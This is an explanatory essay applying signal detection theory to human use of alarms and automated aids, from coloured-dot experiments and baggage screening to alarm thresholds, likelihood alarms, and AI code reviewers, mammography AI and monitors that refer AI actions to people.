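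Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, found similar performance on the same task with four other formats: a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, a verbal expression of confidence, and a verbal expression combined with a visual scale. A likelihood ratio is already in the form that the ideal calculation needs, so the unfamiliar scale of the raw numbers can't be the whole problem. The result fits better with the researchers' earlier suggestion that people avoid the effort of reading and remembering the number.

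People seem to combine judgments more efficiently with each other than with an automated aid. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (McCarley, 2020) reports that teams of a person and an aid with a d' of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of people. Two people can argue about a case, and each can give way to the other, but the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

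### What a shift in criterion can't prove

Participants moved their criteria towards the aid's answers. In the pooled data, the average criterion was −0.54 after a yes from the aid and 0.60 after a no, while the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. This suggests that people use the contingent criterion strategy but move their criteria only about half as far as they should.

But the calculated criterion also shifts if an operator keeps a single criterion and sometimes gives in to the aid, like the coin-tossing operator described earlier. Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts to their data, allowing each person to give in at a different rate. The two fit almost equally well, scoring 2375 for the shifting criterion and 2374 for giving in. Lower scores are better, and a difference of at least 3 would count as considerable evidence for the lower-scoring account. Two other accounts, best decides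 (2652) and no/no (4120), fit far worse.

The researchers lean towards the shifting criterion because the other account fit well only if people's rates of giving in to the alarm were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, which they find unlikely. But when Manzey and colleagues gave students fairly unreliable alarms, the students also ranged from ignoring nearly all of them to obeying nearly all.

The size of the benefit is another clue to whether people shift their criterion or sometimes defer to the aid. A typical participant has a d' of 2. If her criterion moved to −0.54 and 0.60, her combined d' should be about 2.9. If she instead kept one criterion and followed the aid in about 35% of the cases where they disagreed, her calculated criteria would be almost the same, but her combined d' would be only about 2.3. The observed value of 2.6 lies between the two. This is only suggestive, because people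 who differ widely in how far they shift will do worse on average than someone who shifts by the average amount.

The two accounts differ on when people overrule the aid. An operator who shifts her criterion does so mainly when her own evidence is strong, whereas the strength of her evidence makes no difference if she defers at random. Tikhomirov and colleagues compared the accounts in two experiments where people judged numerical readings, with signal and noise further apart for some groups than for others. The best-fitting model was a mixture in which a person randomly either shifts her criterion or defers on each trial. If that is right, telling operators to shift their criteria further would address only part of the inefficiency.

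### The same shortfall in other tasks

The shortfall also appears with images more realistic than coloured dots. In *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2022), participants looked for knives in X-ray images of bags, again with an aid that was right 93% of the time. Three experiments varied when the aid's answer appeared, how certain the target was and how common knives were. In all three, performance came closest to the coin flip, which is worse than the result with dots.

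*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* reports that screeners' d' fell when the researchers merely told them to say yes more readily, probably because signals vary more than noise in these images, which violates the assumption that both have equal spread. The distance from the ideal is therefore less certain for baggage screeners than for people judging dots. The coin-flip prediction is safer because it starts from averages of hit and false-alarm rates and requires no assumption about the signal and noise distributions until the final conversion to d'.

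Experience may also affect how much people benefit from an aid. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an aid improved detection by novices, whose scores averaged 1.32, but not by certified screeners, whose scores averaged 2.31. An aid much weaker than the screeners could have helped them only slightly, even if they had used it perfectly. But the difference in benefit between the two groups was not quite statistically significant (p = .060).

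Face matching gives the clearest case of people doing worse than their aid. The task is to decide whether a photograph, such as one in a passport, shows the person presenting it, which is surprisingly hard with strangers. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, studied people helped by a simulated facial recognition system. Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, reanalysed five of the pair's experiments. The assisted people consistently performed worse than the system alone, and their results came closest to the least efficient strategies. Correlated errors can't explain this shortfall. If people and the system find the same faces difficult, the best combination is worse than the formulas predict, but it is never worse than the system alone, because people can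 always copy its answer.

### Good aids, poor aids and hard tasks

Bartlett and McCarley (2021), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, varied the aid's accuracy. Aids that were right 85% or 96% of the time improved performance, but one that was right 60% of the time did not. However, people came close to the best result possible with the 60% aid, while they fell far short of the best result possible with the more accurate aids.

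That doesn't mean that they handled the poor aid skilfully. As Bartlett points out in her thesis, the best strategy for a nearly useless aid is to ignore it, so people who neglect every aid will look efficient with a bad one. (A useless aid, in a task with two equally common answers, is right 50% of the time. One that was always wrong would be perfectly informative.)

For example, suppose an operator has a d' of 2 and shifts her criterion by 0.5 in favor of the aid's answer, however good the aid is.

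| Aid is right | Best shift | Combined d' with the best shift | Combined d' with a shift of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 2.04 | 1.96 |
| 85% | 0.87 | 2.64 | 2.53 |
| 96% | 1.59 | 3.66 | 2.86 |

She gives too much weight to the first two aids and too little to the others. With the 60% aid, she shifts more than twice as far as she should but loses only 0.08, compared with 0.80 with the 96% aid. Researchers who measured only her performance would hardly notice her mistake with the 60% aid.

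People respond to an aid's quality, but not enough. In the studies that Meyer and Kuchar review, participants gave valid aids too little weight and worthless ones too much. Meyer and Kuchar connect the first error with "sluggish beta", a much older finding that people adjust their criterion too little when signals become more or less common, or when the payoffs change. Researchers have found it in industrial inspection, the reading of dental X-rays and military target detection. An alert changes the probability of a signal, so people who respond sluggishly to base rates should also respond sluggishly to alerts.

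People also shift their criteria too little when no machine is advising them, and the shortfall grows when the evidence is weak. *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* describes an experiment without any aid, in which one answer was sometimes more common than the other. Participants' criteria were further from optimal when the images had lower contrast, and autistic and non-autistic people did not differ in this. Since the best shift grows as d' falls, a person who keeps shifting by the same amount falls further short.

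*Leaving money on the table* tested both effects together by varying task difficulty and aid reliability across 127 participants. Performance fell furthest below the optimum with the most reliable aid and with the hardest task, the conditions in which a designer would most want people to use the aid.

One reason the shift could be too small is that percentages understate how quickly an aid's value rises near the top of the scale. An aid that is right 60% of the time has odds of 1.5 to 1 of being right. At 85% the odds are nearly 6 to 1, and at 96% they are 24 to 1. The best shift depends on the logarithm of these odds, and it grows slightly more between 85% and 96% than between 60% and 85%. A person who responds in proportion to the percentage will treat a very good aid as only a little better than a fairly good one. She also has to know her own accuracy, which is hard to judge without a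 record of her errors.

People respond even to a worthless aid, perhaps because they take its presence as a sign that it must be useful, or because they need many trials to become sure that it isn't. Attention can also matter. Meyer and Kuchar describe a 1974 study by Ingleby in which people listened for a sound with the help of a visual cue. The listeners generally gave the cue too little weight, but when it was highly valid they seemed to listen less carefully and depend on it more, even though the sound alone was still the better guide.

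### What a detection score leaves out

Raising d' is arguably not the only reason to install an alarm. Even a fairly insensitive alarm can save effort, and Meyer and Kuchar also cite research on nuclear power plants, where experienced operators use aids for purposes beyond detection, such as keeping track of the plant's state. If a carburettor alarm lets a pilot spend less time on the engine gauges, she may fly a safer approach even if she detects ice no better than before.

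The objection is sound for cockpits and control rooms, but it applies much less to the results with coloured dots, because participants there had no other task. Copying the aid would have been easiest and would have given them a higher score, yet most of them evidently kept judging the images for themselves. They may have found the task more interesting that way, or felt that copying was not what the researchers had asked them to do.

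Effort also counts against some combinations of person and aid. An operator who must examine 1,000 cases to correct a net six or seven of the aid's errors could probably spend her time better elsewhere. It may still be worth keeping her, for example if the sensor might fail in a way that only a person would notice. That benefit won't appear in a d' measured while the aid is working normally. Meyer and Kuchar advise that if an aid doesn't improve detection, its designers should be able to say what else it improves, and otherwise should think twice about adding it.

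## Where to set the alarm threshold

A designer who tests an alarm on its own can count its misses and false alarms, decide how bad each error is, and choose the threshold with the smallest total loss. Sorkin and Woods describe this as usual practice, and their analysis shows that it doesn't give the best results when a person makes the final decision. Moving the threshold changes the PPV and the NPV, so the operator's best criteria change too.

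The table gives the expected counts for an aid with a d' of 2 in 10,000 cases, of which 100 (1%) are events.

| | Liberal threshold | Neutral threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 98% | 84% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| Alerts | 5,048 | 1,655 | 275 |
| True alerts | 98 | 84 | 50 |
| PPV | 1.9% | 5.1% | 18% |
| Events without an alert | 2 | 16 | 50 |
| Silences per missed event | about 2,200 | about 530 | about 190 |

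With the liberal threshold, reliance is easy to justify, because an event is present in only about one of every 2,200 silences. Compliance is harder to justify, because an alert raises the probability of an event only from 1% to 1.9%, and the operator has to deal with about 52 alerts for every true one.

With the strict threshold, she gets an alert in about one case in 36, and nearly one alert in five is true, so complying takes much less of her time. But the alarm misses half of the events. She must either accept missing them too or keep watching the 9,725 silent cases herself, which removes much of the benefit of having an alarm.

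The neutral threshold is a compromise, at which the aid gives 20 alerts for every true one and misses 16 events. To make most of the alerts true, the designer would have to make the aid so strict that it caught fewer than one event in five.

### Solving for the threshold and the criterion together

Suppose that each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 30. Suppose also that the operator, like the aid, has a d' of 2, and that their errors are unrelated. The next table gives the total loss over the 10,000 cases.

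| What the operator does | Liberal | Neutral | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every alert and relies on every silence | 5,018 | 2,047 | 1,725 |
| Judges each alert for herself and relies on every silence | 1,255 | 1,098 | 1,647 |
| Judges every case, with the best criterion after an alert and after silence | 1,251 | 1,003 | 1,114 |

If she obeys every alert, the pair performs exactly like the aid alone, and the strict threshold is best. If she uses her own judgment, the neutral threshold is better, because she can dismiss 78% of its false alerts but cannot catch an event she never looks at.

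The same reasoning gives a general formula. The best threshold for the aid alone, expressed as a beta, is U(1 − b)/b, as it is for an unaided person. If the operator decides, that value has to be multiplied by

(her false-alarm rate after an alert − her false-alarm rate after silence) / (her hit rate after an alert − her hit rate after silence)

If she always obeys the aid, both differences are 1 and the threshold does not change. The better she is at rejecting false alerts while accepting true ones, the smaller the fraction becomes, and the lower the threshold should be.

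The alarm threshold and the operator's criteria have to be worked out together. The best threshold depends on her rates, which depend on her criteria. Her criteria depend on the alarm's predictive values, which depend on the threshold. Meyer and Kuchar call this a coupled relationship. One way to solve it is to try a threshold, work out her best criteria, use them to calculate a new threshold, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

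In the example, the best threshold for the aid alone gives 66% hits and 5.5% false alarms. When an operator judges the alerts and relies on silence, the best threshold gives 87% hits and 20% false alarms. Using the aid-alone threshold with that operator would raise their combined loss from about 1,090 to about 1,330.

These figures leave out the time and effort of examining alerts, and the operator examines 1,655 of them at the neutral setting. If examining an alert is more than about 0.38 times as bad for her as a false alarm, the strict threshold is the best of the three settings, and she should obey its alerts without looking. An operator with time to spare should therefore have a lower threshold than a busy one. Sorkin and Woods likewise say that designers can make large gains by adjusting the aid to the operator's workload.

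Wickens and Colcombe cite the same analysis for a stronger claim, that a person with an aid may do better than the person alone only when the aid's false-alarm rate is fairly low. In the example, the aid helps at all three thresholds if the operator uses the best criteria. She would lose about 1,580 judging all 10,000 cases without the aid, which is more than she loses with it at any of the thresholds. But the example assumes that her attention is unlimited and that her errors are unrelated to the aid's, while Sorkin and Woods modelled an operator and an aid whose evidence is partly correlated.

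### The fail-safe argument

Designers tend to set alarm thresholds very low, which Onnasch and colleagues describe as the engineering fail-safe approach. The argument is that a doubtful reading should trigger the alarm, because a missed fire or engine failure can kill people, whereas a false alarm wastes a little time.

A liberal threshold is right if a miss is bad enough and someone acts on every alert. For the aid in the example, it beats the neutral threshold when a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. For many real hazards, a miss is at least that much worse.

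The weak point is the assumption that someone acts on every alert. The liberal threshold gives an alert for 98 events and the neutral one for 84, so the liberal threshold loses its advantage if the operator responds to its true alerts less than 86% as often as to the neutral one's. The cry-wolf effect could easily cause a drop of that size. Lowering the threshold to prevent misses may then only move them from the device to the operator, who also loses time to the extra alerts.

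Some evidence favours low thresholds. When Wickens and Colcombe lowered the threshold of their alert, pilots' sensitivity (d') in telling conflicts from harmless traffic rose from 1.89 to 3.38, although the alert's own sensitivity hardly changed. The pilots' tracking also improved. The researchers can't fully explain the size of the gain, but they suggest that pilots responded more slowly to an alert that was often false, which gave a conflict more time to develop and become obvious. Each experiment used a different group of only 12 pilots, so differences between the groups may explain some of the gain.

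Wickens and Colcombe conclude that a fairly low threshold is justified, but they warn against extending this to extreme settings. About 70% of their alerts were true even after the change. In the example, the PPV at the liberal threshold is 1.9%, and we can infer little from their experiment about how pilots would treat an alarm like that.

Strict thresholds can also take up people's attention. Onnasch and colleagues had 65 students watch engine gauges in a flight simulation while doing two other tasks. Some had no alarm. The others had one that gave no false alarms but caught only 69%, 75%, 88% or 94% of the failures. Students with any of these alarms did better on the gauges than those without one. However, students with the 69% alarm had to put more attention into monitoring, and they did worse on one of the other tasks. Raising the threshold to reduce interruptions may lead people to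 use the time saved to check for misses, at least where misses are common enough to notice.

Onnasch and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which found that automation with a reliability below about 70% was worse than no automation. If reliability means the share of cases the aid gets right, that figure is a poor design rule for rare events. The three settings in the example are right in 50%, 84% and 97% of cases, so the rule would favour the strict one, which misses half of the events.

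### Starting from the probability that an alarm is true

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) consider the problem from the driver's point of view in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that most warnings are false, and drivers dislike false warnings, so the designer needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the proportion of warnings that are correct.

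A designer can choose a PPV first and work backwards. Rearranging Bayes' theorem gives the ratio that the aid must achieve:

H/F = PPV/(1 − PPV) × (1 − b)/b

When the event occurs in 1% of cases, half of the alerts will be true only if the hit rate is 99 times the false-alarm rate. An aid with a d' of 2 can reach that ratio only with a threshold so high that it catches just 18% of events. To catch 95% of events while keeping half of its alerts true, it would need a d' of about 4. A designer can use this calculation to tell whether moving the threshold can solve the problem or whether she needs a better sensor. Real collisions have a base rate much lower than 1%, so the required ratio is even higher.

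On the road, the threshold also affects when the warning comes. Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids* that an earlier warning gives the driver more time to avoid the hazard but is more likely to be unnecessary, either because the sensor was wrong or because the situation changes and the hazard goes away. Wickens and Colcombe make the same point about aircraft, where an earlier alert depends on a less certain prediction of the two flight paths.

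Aiming for a high positive predictive value (PPV) delays the warning. A warning that sounds only when a crash is almost certain will nearly always be true, but it leaves no time to brake. Judging early warnings by their PPV may also overstate the harm they do, since Lees and Lee found that drivers kept complying after unnecessary warnings whose cause they could see.

### Letting users choose

A single factory setting can't suit everyone. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues give the example of children in intensive care. A child's normal heart rate depends on age, so a single limit would produce needless alarms for some children. Many devices let users adjust the threshold for reasons like this.

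Botzer and colleagues cite an early experiment by Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen (1998) in which people who adjusted their own thresholds did almost as well as people whose system chose the best one automatically. But those who adjusted their own thresholds moved them in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

Botzer and colleagues then tested what information would help. In their first experiment, 72 engineering students did simulated quality control and set the threshold for a red or green cue by moving a marker along a bar. They could change the threshold after every ten products. The fault probability was either 15% or 85%, and students lost 120 points for one type of error and 50 for the other.

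All the students knew the fault probability and the penalties. One group got no other information, a second saw the hit and false-alarm rates for each threshold they considered, and the third saw the predictive values.

| | Best setting | Shown predictive values | Shown hit and false-alarm rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-beta when faults went from 85% to 15% | 3.5 | about 3.6 | about 1.2 |
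| Average loss per product | – | 8.7 points | 9.9 points |

The group with no extra information lost 11.8 points per product, significantly more than the group with predictive values. The middle group did not differ reliably from either.

The penalties influenced students' settings much less than they should have. When false alarms became the more heavily penalized error, the best log-beta rose by 1.7, but students raised theirs by less than 0.5 on average. Extra information didn't help, and in a second experiment, students with the predictive values were further from the best setting when misses were penalized much more than false alarms and faults were fairly uncommon.

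This may be because students commonly reported trying to get one of the displayed probabilities to about 95% while keeping the other at about 85%. That strategy works well enough when the best threshold depends mostly on the fault probability, but it rules out the low PPV that is sometimes needed to avoid serious misses.

Insisting on a high PPV could be disastrous when events are rare. Botzer and colleagues note that if faults occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 products, people who insisted on a PPV above .80 would set an extremely high threshold and detect very few faults. Even at a base rate of 1%, a user who demanded a PPV of .80 from an aid with a d' of 2 would catch only about 5 events in 100. Nobody in the experiments faced such low base rates, so people might change their strategy once they saw how few events they were catching.

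The researchers recommend setting thresholds automatically from a formal model where possible, and otherwise showing users the predictive values. The students in their study had only the aid's cue to go on, so they had the simpler problem of setting the threshold for an aid they should always obey. An operator with her own evidence would also have to consider how good that evidence is and how willing she is to check it.

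### Alarms with more than two levels

A designer can use two or more thresholds in a *likelihood alarm*, which gives different alerts depending on how strong the evidence is. If the aid in the example used both its neutral and strict thresholds, it would give a warning above the strict one and a caution between the two.

| Output | Cases in 10,000 | Events | Probability of an event |
|---|---|---|---|
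| Warning | 275 | 50 | 18% |
| Caution | 1,380 | 34 | 2.5% |
| Silence | 8,345 | 16 | 0.2% |

The operator gets the same 1,655 alerts as with the neutral threshold, but she now knows which ones are more likely to be real. If she judges each alert with the best criterion for its level, her total loss falls from 1,098 to about 990. She could also obey every warning and examine only the cautions, which would give her 275 fewer alerts to examine and a loss of about 1,070. If she ignores the cautions, however, the device works like the strict alarm again, and she fails to respond to half of the events.

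Separating warnings from cautions can't leave an ideal operator worse off, because she could always treat them alike. But real operators have to notice and remember the difference, and in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments, people made little use of the strength of evidence an aid reported.

Experiments with likelihood alarms have produced conflicting results. Wickens and Colcombe report that Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) found that a likelihood alarm improved performance on the monitored task when a simultaneous tracking task was hard, but did not affect the tracking. They also cite St. John and Manes (2002), who found that likelihood information made people more accurate in a visual search with no second task.

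Wickens and Colcombe found no general benefit from a three-level alert, which added an amber border, or a voice saying "traffic traffic", for aircraft predicted to pass close to the three-mile limit that defined a conflict. In the first experiment, pilots detected conflicts no more accurately with it than with the plain alert, and their average tracking error was higher (282 against 265). In the second, the three-level alert made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard, the condition in which Sorkin and colleagues had found a gain.

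The design of the alert may explain much of this. In the first experiment, 30 of the 37 top-level alerts (81%) were true, compared with 78% of the plain alerts. In the second, 71% of the top-level alerts and 72% of the plain alerts were true. So a top-level alert gave pilots almost no more reason to act at once than a plain one, and they had an extra category to interpret. In the worked example, by contrast, the warning is more than three times as likely to be true as an alert from the neutral threshold.

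The results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when the levels differ greatly in PPV. They do show that adding a level doesn't always help, and that the drawbacks can appear when the operator is busiest. A designer should check how much the levels differ in PPV before expecting people to respond differently to each level.

### Telling people how often the alarm is wrong

Another option is to leave the threshold low and warn people about the false alarms. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* tested this with 70 people who looked for mines in sonar images. An automated system with a d' of 2 drew a rectangle around anything it classed as a mine. Each person used it at two thresholds, and half were told the false-alarm rate before each block.

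| Setting | False alarms in 50 images without a mine | Misses in 50 images with a mine | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower false-alarm rate | 6 | 11 | .87 | .80 |
| Higher false-alarm rate | 12 | 5 | .79 | .88 |

People who didn't know the rate said "mine" more readily when the system did, and their average c fell from 1.12 to 1.01. The informed group's average c fell from 1.12 to 1.09, which was not significant. The researchers consider the steadier criterion desirable because mines were equally common in both blocks. The contingent criterion model is roughly consistent with this, as it predicts that overall c should differ by only about 0.05 between the two settings for an ideal operator as accurate as these participants were alone.

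Informed participants also trusted the system more. Their trust did not depend on which threshold it was using, however, and they were no better at telling mines from other objects. Both groups were very reluctant to report a mine, even though half of the images contained one, and the information did nothing to correct this. (Part of that reluctance may come from the scoring, because a click in the wrong part of the image didn't count as a hit.)

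The wording of the message may have limited the benefit. Participants read that they should expect a false alarm on 24% or 12% of "the trials", but those percentages applied only to images without a mine. False alarms made up 12% and 6% of all trials. Participants also had to work out for themselves how believable an alert or a silence was, and the researchers suggest testing a message that gives the PPV instead.

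The PPV is harder to supply. A manufacturer can print a false-alarm rate in the manual, but the PPV also depends on how common mines are in the area being searched, which someone has to estimate. Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment by Bustamante (2005) that avoided this difficulty by giving people information to check each alarm. Only 18% of the alarms were true, the same share as at the strict threshold in the example, and people who could check were better at separating the true alarms from the false ones.

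## What carries over to AI that flags or stays silent

A carburettor alarm is built to detect one kind of event, so it is obvious what counts as an alert or a miss. With AI, researchers have to define "case", "signal", "alert" and "silence" before they can measure compliance and reliance. The table gives one way to do this for three kinds of system.

| | Software that marks scans | Code reviewer | Monitor of AI outputs or actions |
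|---|---|---|---|
| Case | A scan, or a region of it | A proposed change, a file or a line | An output, an action or a whole session |
| Signal | Disease | A problem worth fixing | Something a responsible person would stop |
| Alert | A mark | A comment | A referral to a person |
| Silence | No mark | No comment | The output or action goes ahead |
| Compliance | Calling the patient back for tests | Changing the code | Blocking the output or action |
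| Reliance | Passing the scan as normal | Accepting the code as it is | Leaving unreferred cases alone |

How often an aid sounds or stays silent can depend heavily on what counts as a case. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* describes an AI that reviews pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The AI comments in 71% of reviews, averages about 5.1 comments per review, and makes no comment in the other 29%. It therefore sounds most of the time if each pull request is a case, but is nearly always silent if each line of code is a case, even within the pull requests it comments on. A developer who fixes the five problems it found and accepts the rest of the code unread is complying with its comments and relying on its silence in the same review.

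A monitor differs from the other two systems because the person usually never sees the cases it doesn't flag. A radiologist still looks at an unmarked scan and can apply a stricter criterion to it. Someone who receives only a monitor's referrals has no evidence about the other actions, so she relies completely on the monitor's silence unless she checks the logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human monitoring of AI as signal detection, lists timely access to the relevant cues as a precondition for success.

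*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each decision from one who intervenes on exceptions. Only the second person has an alarm. GitHub's *Application card* describes a command-line agent that requires the first kind of oversight, asking permission before it changes a file or runs a command. The same prompt appears whether the action is harmful or harmless, so its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, and its PPV equals the base rate of harmful actions. The prompt gives the user a chance to stop the action but no reason to suspect it. A monitor that refers exceptions to a person can do better if it can tell harmful actions from unusual ones.

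### AI that labels every case

Some systems give an answer for every case. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI acted as the first reader of mammograms, and a human second reader could overturn its opinion. When a system explicitly reports "no problem found", compliance means agreeing with its positive advice and reliance means agreeing with its negative advice. Researchers can still measure both.

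Much of the laboratory evidence on reliance comes from aids that label every case, including those with green all-clear cues in the experiments by Douer and Meyer and by Wiczorek and colleagues. Those results should transfer more easily to AI that does the same than to AI that stays silent, because a green cue reminds people each time that the aid has classified the case, while silence is easy to overlook.

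A product can also move from one kind to the other. According to GitHub's documentation, every Copilot review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve. By default this doesn't count towards the approvals a project requires, but an organisation can let Copilot's approval count as a colleague's would. A change may then meet the requirement without a second person reading it, which leaves no human agreement to measure.

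AI researchers usually divide responses by whether the advice was correct. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Each term covers two quite different errors:

| AI's answer | Accepting it when it is wrong | Rejecting it when it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Acting on a false alert | Dismissing a true alert |
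| No problem | Missing what the AI missed | Acting when nothing is wrong |

Lowering an AI's threshold for flagging gives people more chances to follow a false flag and fewer chances to trust its silence when it has missed a problem. A single over-reliance score combines these errors, so it could stay the same while the harm changed a great deal. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and separates this from the person's difficulty in telling cases apart. That probability measures dependence, and researchers could calculate it separately for positive and negative advice.

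When an AI can give more than two answers, we first have to decide which ones count as an alert and which count as silence. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which a simulated AI suggested a category for each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard reporting scale. Categories 4 and 5 both normally lead to a biopsy, so a suggestion of 4 where 5 is correct would still be a correct alert despite the wrong rating.

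### What silence can mean

An AI may stay silent because it checked the case and found nothing, because it found a possible problem but its confidence was too low to flag it, or because it never checked.

An alarm can stay silent despite weak evidence of a problem, because it sounds only when the evidence reaches a threshold. In the mammography study *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), the AI marked a region only if it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Readers couldn't tell whether an unmarked region had scored 0 or 9.

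Users can now set an AI's alert threshold in plain words. In its *Copilot Code Review Instructions* (2026), the software company Supabase tells its AI reviewer to comment only when it is more than 85% confident, because the team acts on fewer than 20% of its default suggestions. If the confidence were accurate and developers acted on every comment, this threshold would be best when a false comment was nearly six times as bad as a missed problem (0.85/0.15). That ratio might be reasonable for untidy code but not for a security hole. The model's confidence may also differ from how often it is right, so nobody can tell the actual threshold from the instruction.

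Cases the AI doesn't check are a bigger departure from the alarm model. Until GitHub removed the limit in August 2026, Copilot could not review pull requests of more than 300 files or 20,000 lines (GitHub, 2026). It still skips files that an organisation has excluded, and by default it doesn't review a pull request again when a developer adds changes.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 files contain a problem. The AI skips 200 files at random and comments on 80% of the remaining files with a problem and 10% of those without one.

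| | Files without a comment | Of these, with a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 664 | 16 | 2.4% |
| Not checked | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Total | 864 | 36 | 4.2% |

More than half of the problems without a comment are in files that the AI never opened. A developer should judge those files as if she had no AI, because she shouldn't rely at all on an aid that is always silent. If she can't tell which files they are, she will be too suspicious of the checked files and too lenient with the unchecked ones. The difference may be larger in practice, because a size limit excludes the biggest changes, which have more room for problems. When one version of Copilot finds no issues, it shows the message "Copilot did not comment on any files", which doesn't make clear whether it checked them all.

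Doctors face the same ambiguity when software doesn't flag a brain scan. The FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022) concerns software that flags scans with a suspected blocked artery so that specialists can read them sooner. The FDA warned that an unflagged scan may still show a blockage and that the software may not check every vessel. It wants doctors to read flagged scans first but not to rely on silence at all. Under the contingent criterion model, this discards some information, because silence about a vessel the software checked is weak evidence that the vessel is clear. But a doctor who used that information might easily extend it to vessels the software never checked.

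### Comments on open-ended work

To calculate a false-alarm rate, researchers need to know how many noise cases there were. Douer and Meyer knew this because every block in their experiment had 30 intact items. A pull request has no such number, because an AI reviewer could comment on a line, a missing test or how two files interact, and nobody can count all the comments it rightly didn't make. Without that count, d', c and the NPV are undefined.

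Researchers can still calculate the PPV of the comments and the number of false comments per pull request. They can also estimate the hit rate from code with known problems, which GitHub uses in its internal tests. For the other measures, they have to choose a unit to score, such as whether each file received any comment. But then a comment about the wrong thing in a faulty file counts as a hit.

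It can also be unclear whether a comment is false. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the AI can make incorrect comments because it lacks unwritten knowledge about the project, or code and documents outside the pull request. The same comment might therefore be right in one project and wrong in another.

GitHub now lets developers close a comment as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". If developers closed 40 of 100 comments as "Addressed", 35 as "Won't fix" and 25 as "Incorrect", the positive predictive value would be .40 counting only the "Addressed" comments as true, and .75 counting the "Won't fix" comments as well. Some "Won't fix" comments may, like Lees and Lee's unnecessary collision warnings, do little harm to later compliance.

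Comments can also improve the operator's own evidence, which the contingent criterion model assumes an alert doesn't do. In one of GitHub's examples, Copilot warns that a loop could run forever if a server rejects requests without giving a waiting time. The developer can check this by following the code. She may therefore judge flagged code much better than she would without the AI, but she gets no such help with code the AI doesn't flag.

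Copilot also labels its comments as high, medium or low severity. The label rates how much harm a problem could do, unlike the levels of a likelihood alarm, which show how likely the alarm is to be right. Severity changes the cost of a miss in the formula for beta but does not change the PPV, so "High" does not mean that a comment is probably right.

### Predictive values that expire

An operator learns an alarm's predictive values from experience, and that learning helps only while the values stay the same. GitHub (2025) reports that Copilot produced 80% more comments per pull request after one update. The increase doesn't show whether the update only lowered the threshold or also improved sensitivity. A lower threshold alone would have made the comments less believable and the silence more believable, but with improved sensitivity the update may have made both more believable.

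After an update, developers can find out fairly quickly whether the AI's comments have got worse, because they read them. Changes in its silence are much harder to notice. Suppose the share of comments that are false alarms doubles from 20% to 40%. A developer who knew which ones were false alarms would need about 80 comments from before the update and 80 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change. If the share of wrong silences doubled from 2% to 4%, she would need about 1,100 silent cases from each period, and she would have to check whether the AI had missed a problem in each one. People may therefore adjust their compliance soon after an update but keep relying on silence as they did with the old version. Users' ratings of comments don't solve this, because they don't cover the cases where the AI stayed silent.

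In an editorial quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers might overlook a change in performance after an update to the AI or the mammography machine. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases representative of its own patients.

### Problems that both miss

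A person checks silent cases to find problems the AI missed, and she will find fewer of them if she tends to miss the same ones. Suppose there are 100 true problems. The AI is silent on 20 of them, and the person working alone catches 80. If their errors are independent, she will catch 80% of the AI's 20 misses, or 16. If they both miss the same 12, she will catch only 8.

| Who finds the problem | Independent errors | 12 shared misses |
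|---|---|---|
| Both | 64 | 72 |
| Only the AI | 16 | 8 |
| Only the reader | 16 | 8 |
| Neither | 4 | 12 |

The AI has the same hit rate in both columns, and its silence is wrong equally often, but a second look is worth less when the reader and the AI miss the same problems. Suppose there are also 900 clean cases, and the AI and the reader each wrongly flag 10% of them, independently. The AI then stays silent on 830 cases. A reader who checks them all finds a problem in about one in 52 if all errors are independent, but only one in 104 if she and the AI share 12 misses. Skipping that check therefore misses fewer problems she could have caught when misses are shared, although the AI's silence is no safer. Her own all-clear should also reassure her less when misses are shared. After both have found nothing, a problem remains in about one case in 183 with independent errors, and in one in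 62 with shared misses.

Shared misses also distort the measurement of reliance, because a reader who ignores the AI completely can appear to rely on it. Suppose her criterion without the AI is 0.22 (80% hits, 10% false alarms). Among the silent cases she finds only 8 of 20 problems, because those are the hard ones, and her criterion there comes out at 0.77. The difference of 0.55 looks like reliance. Her d' also appears to fall from 2.1 to 1.0, as if she had stopped paying attention when the AI was silent.

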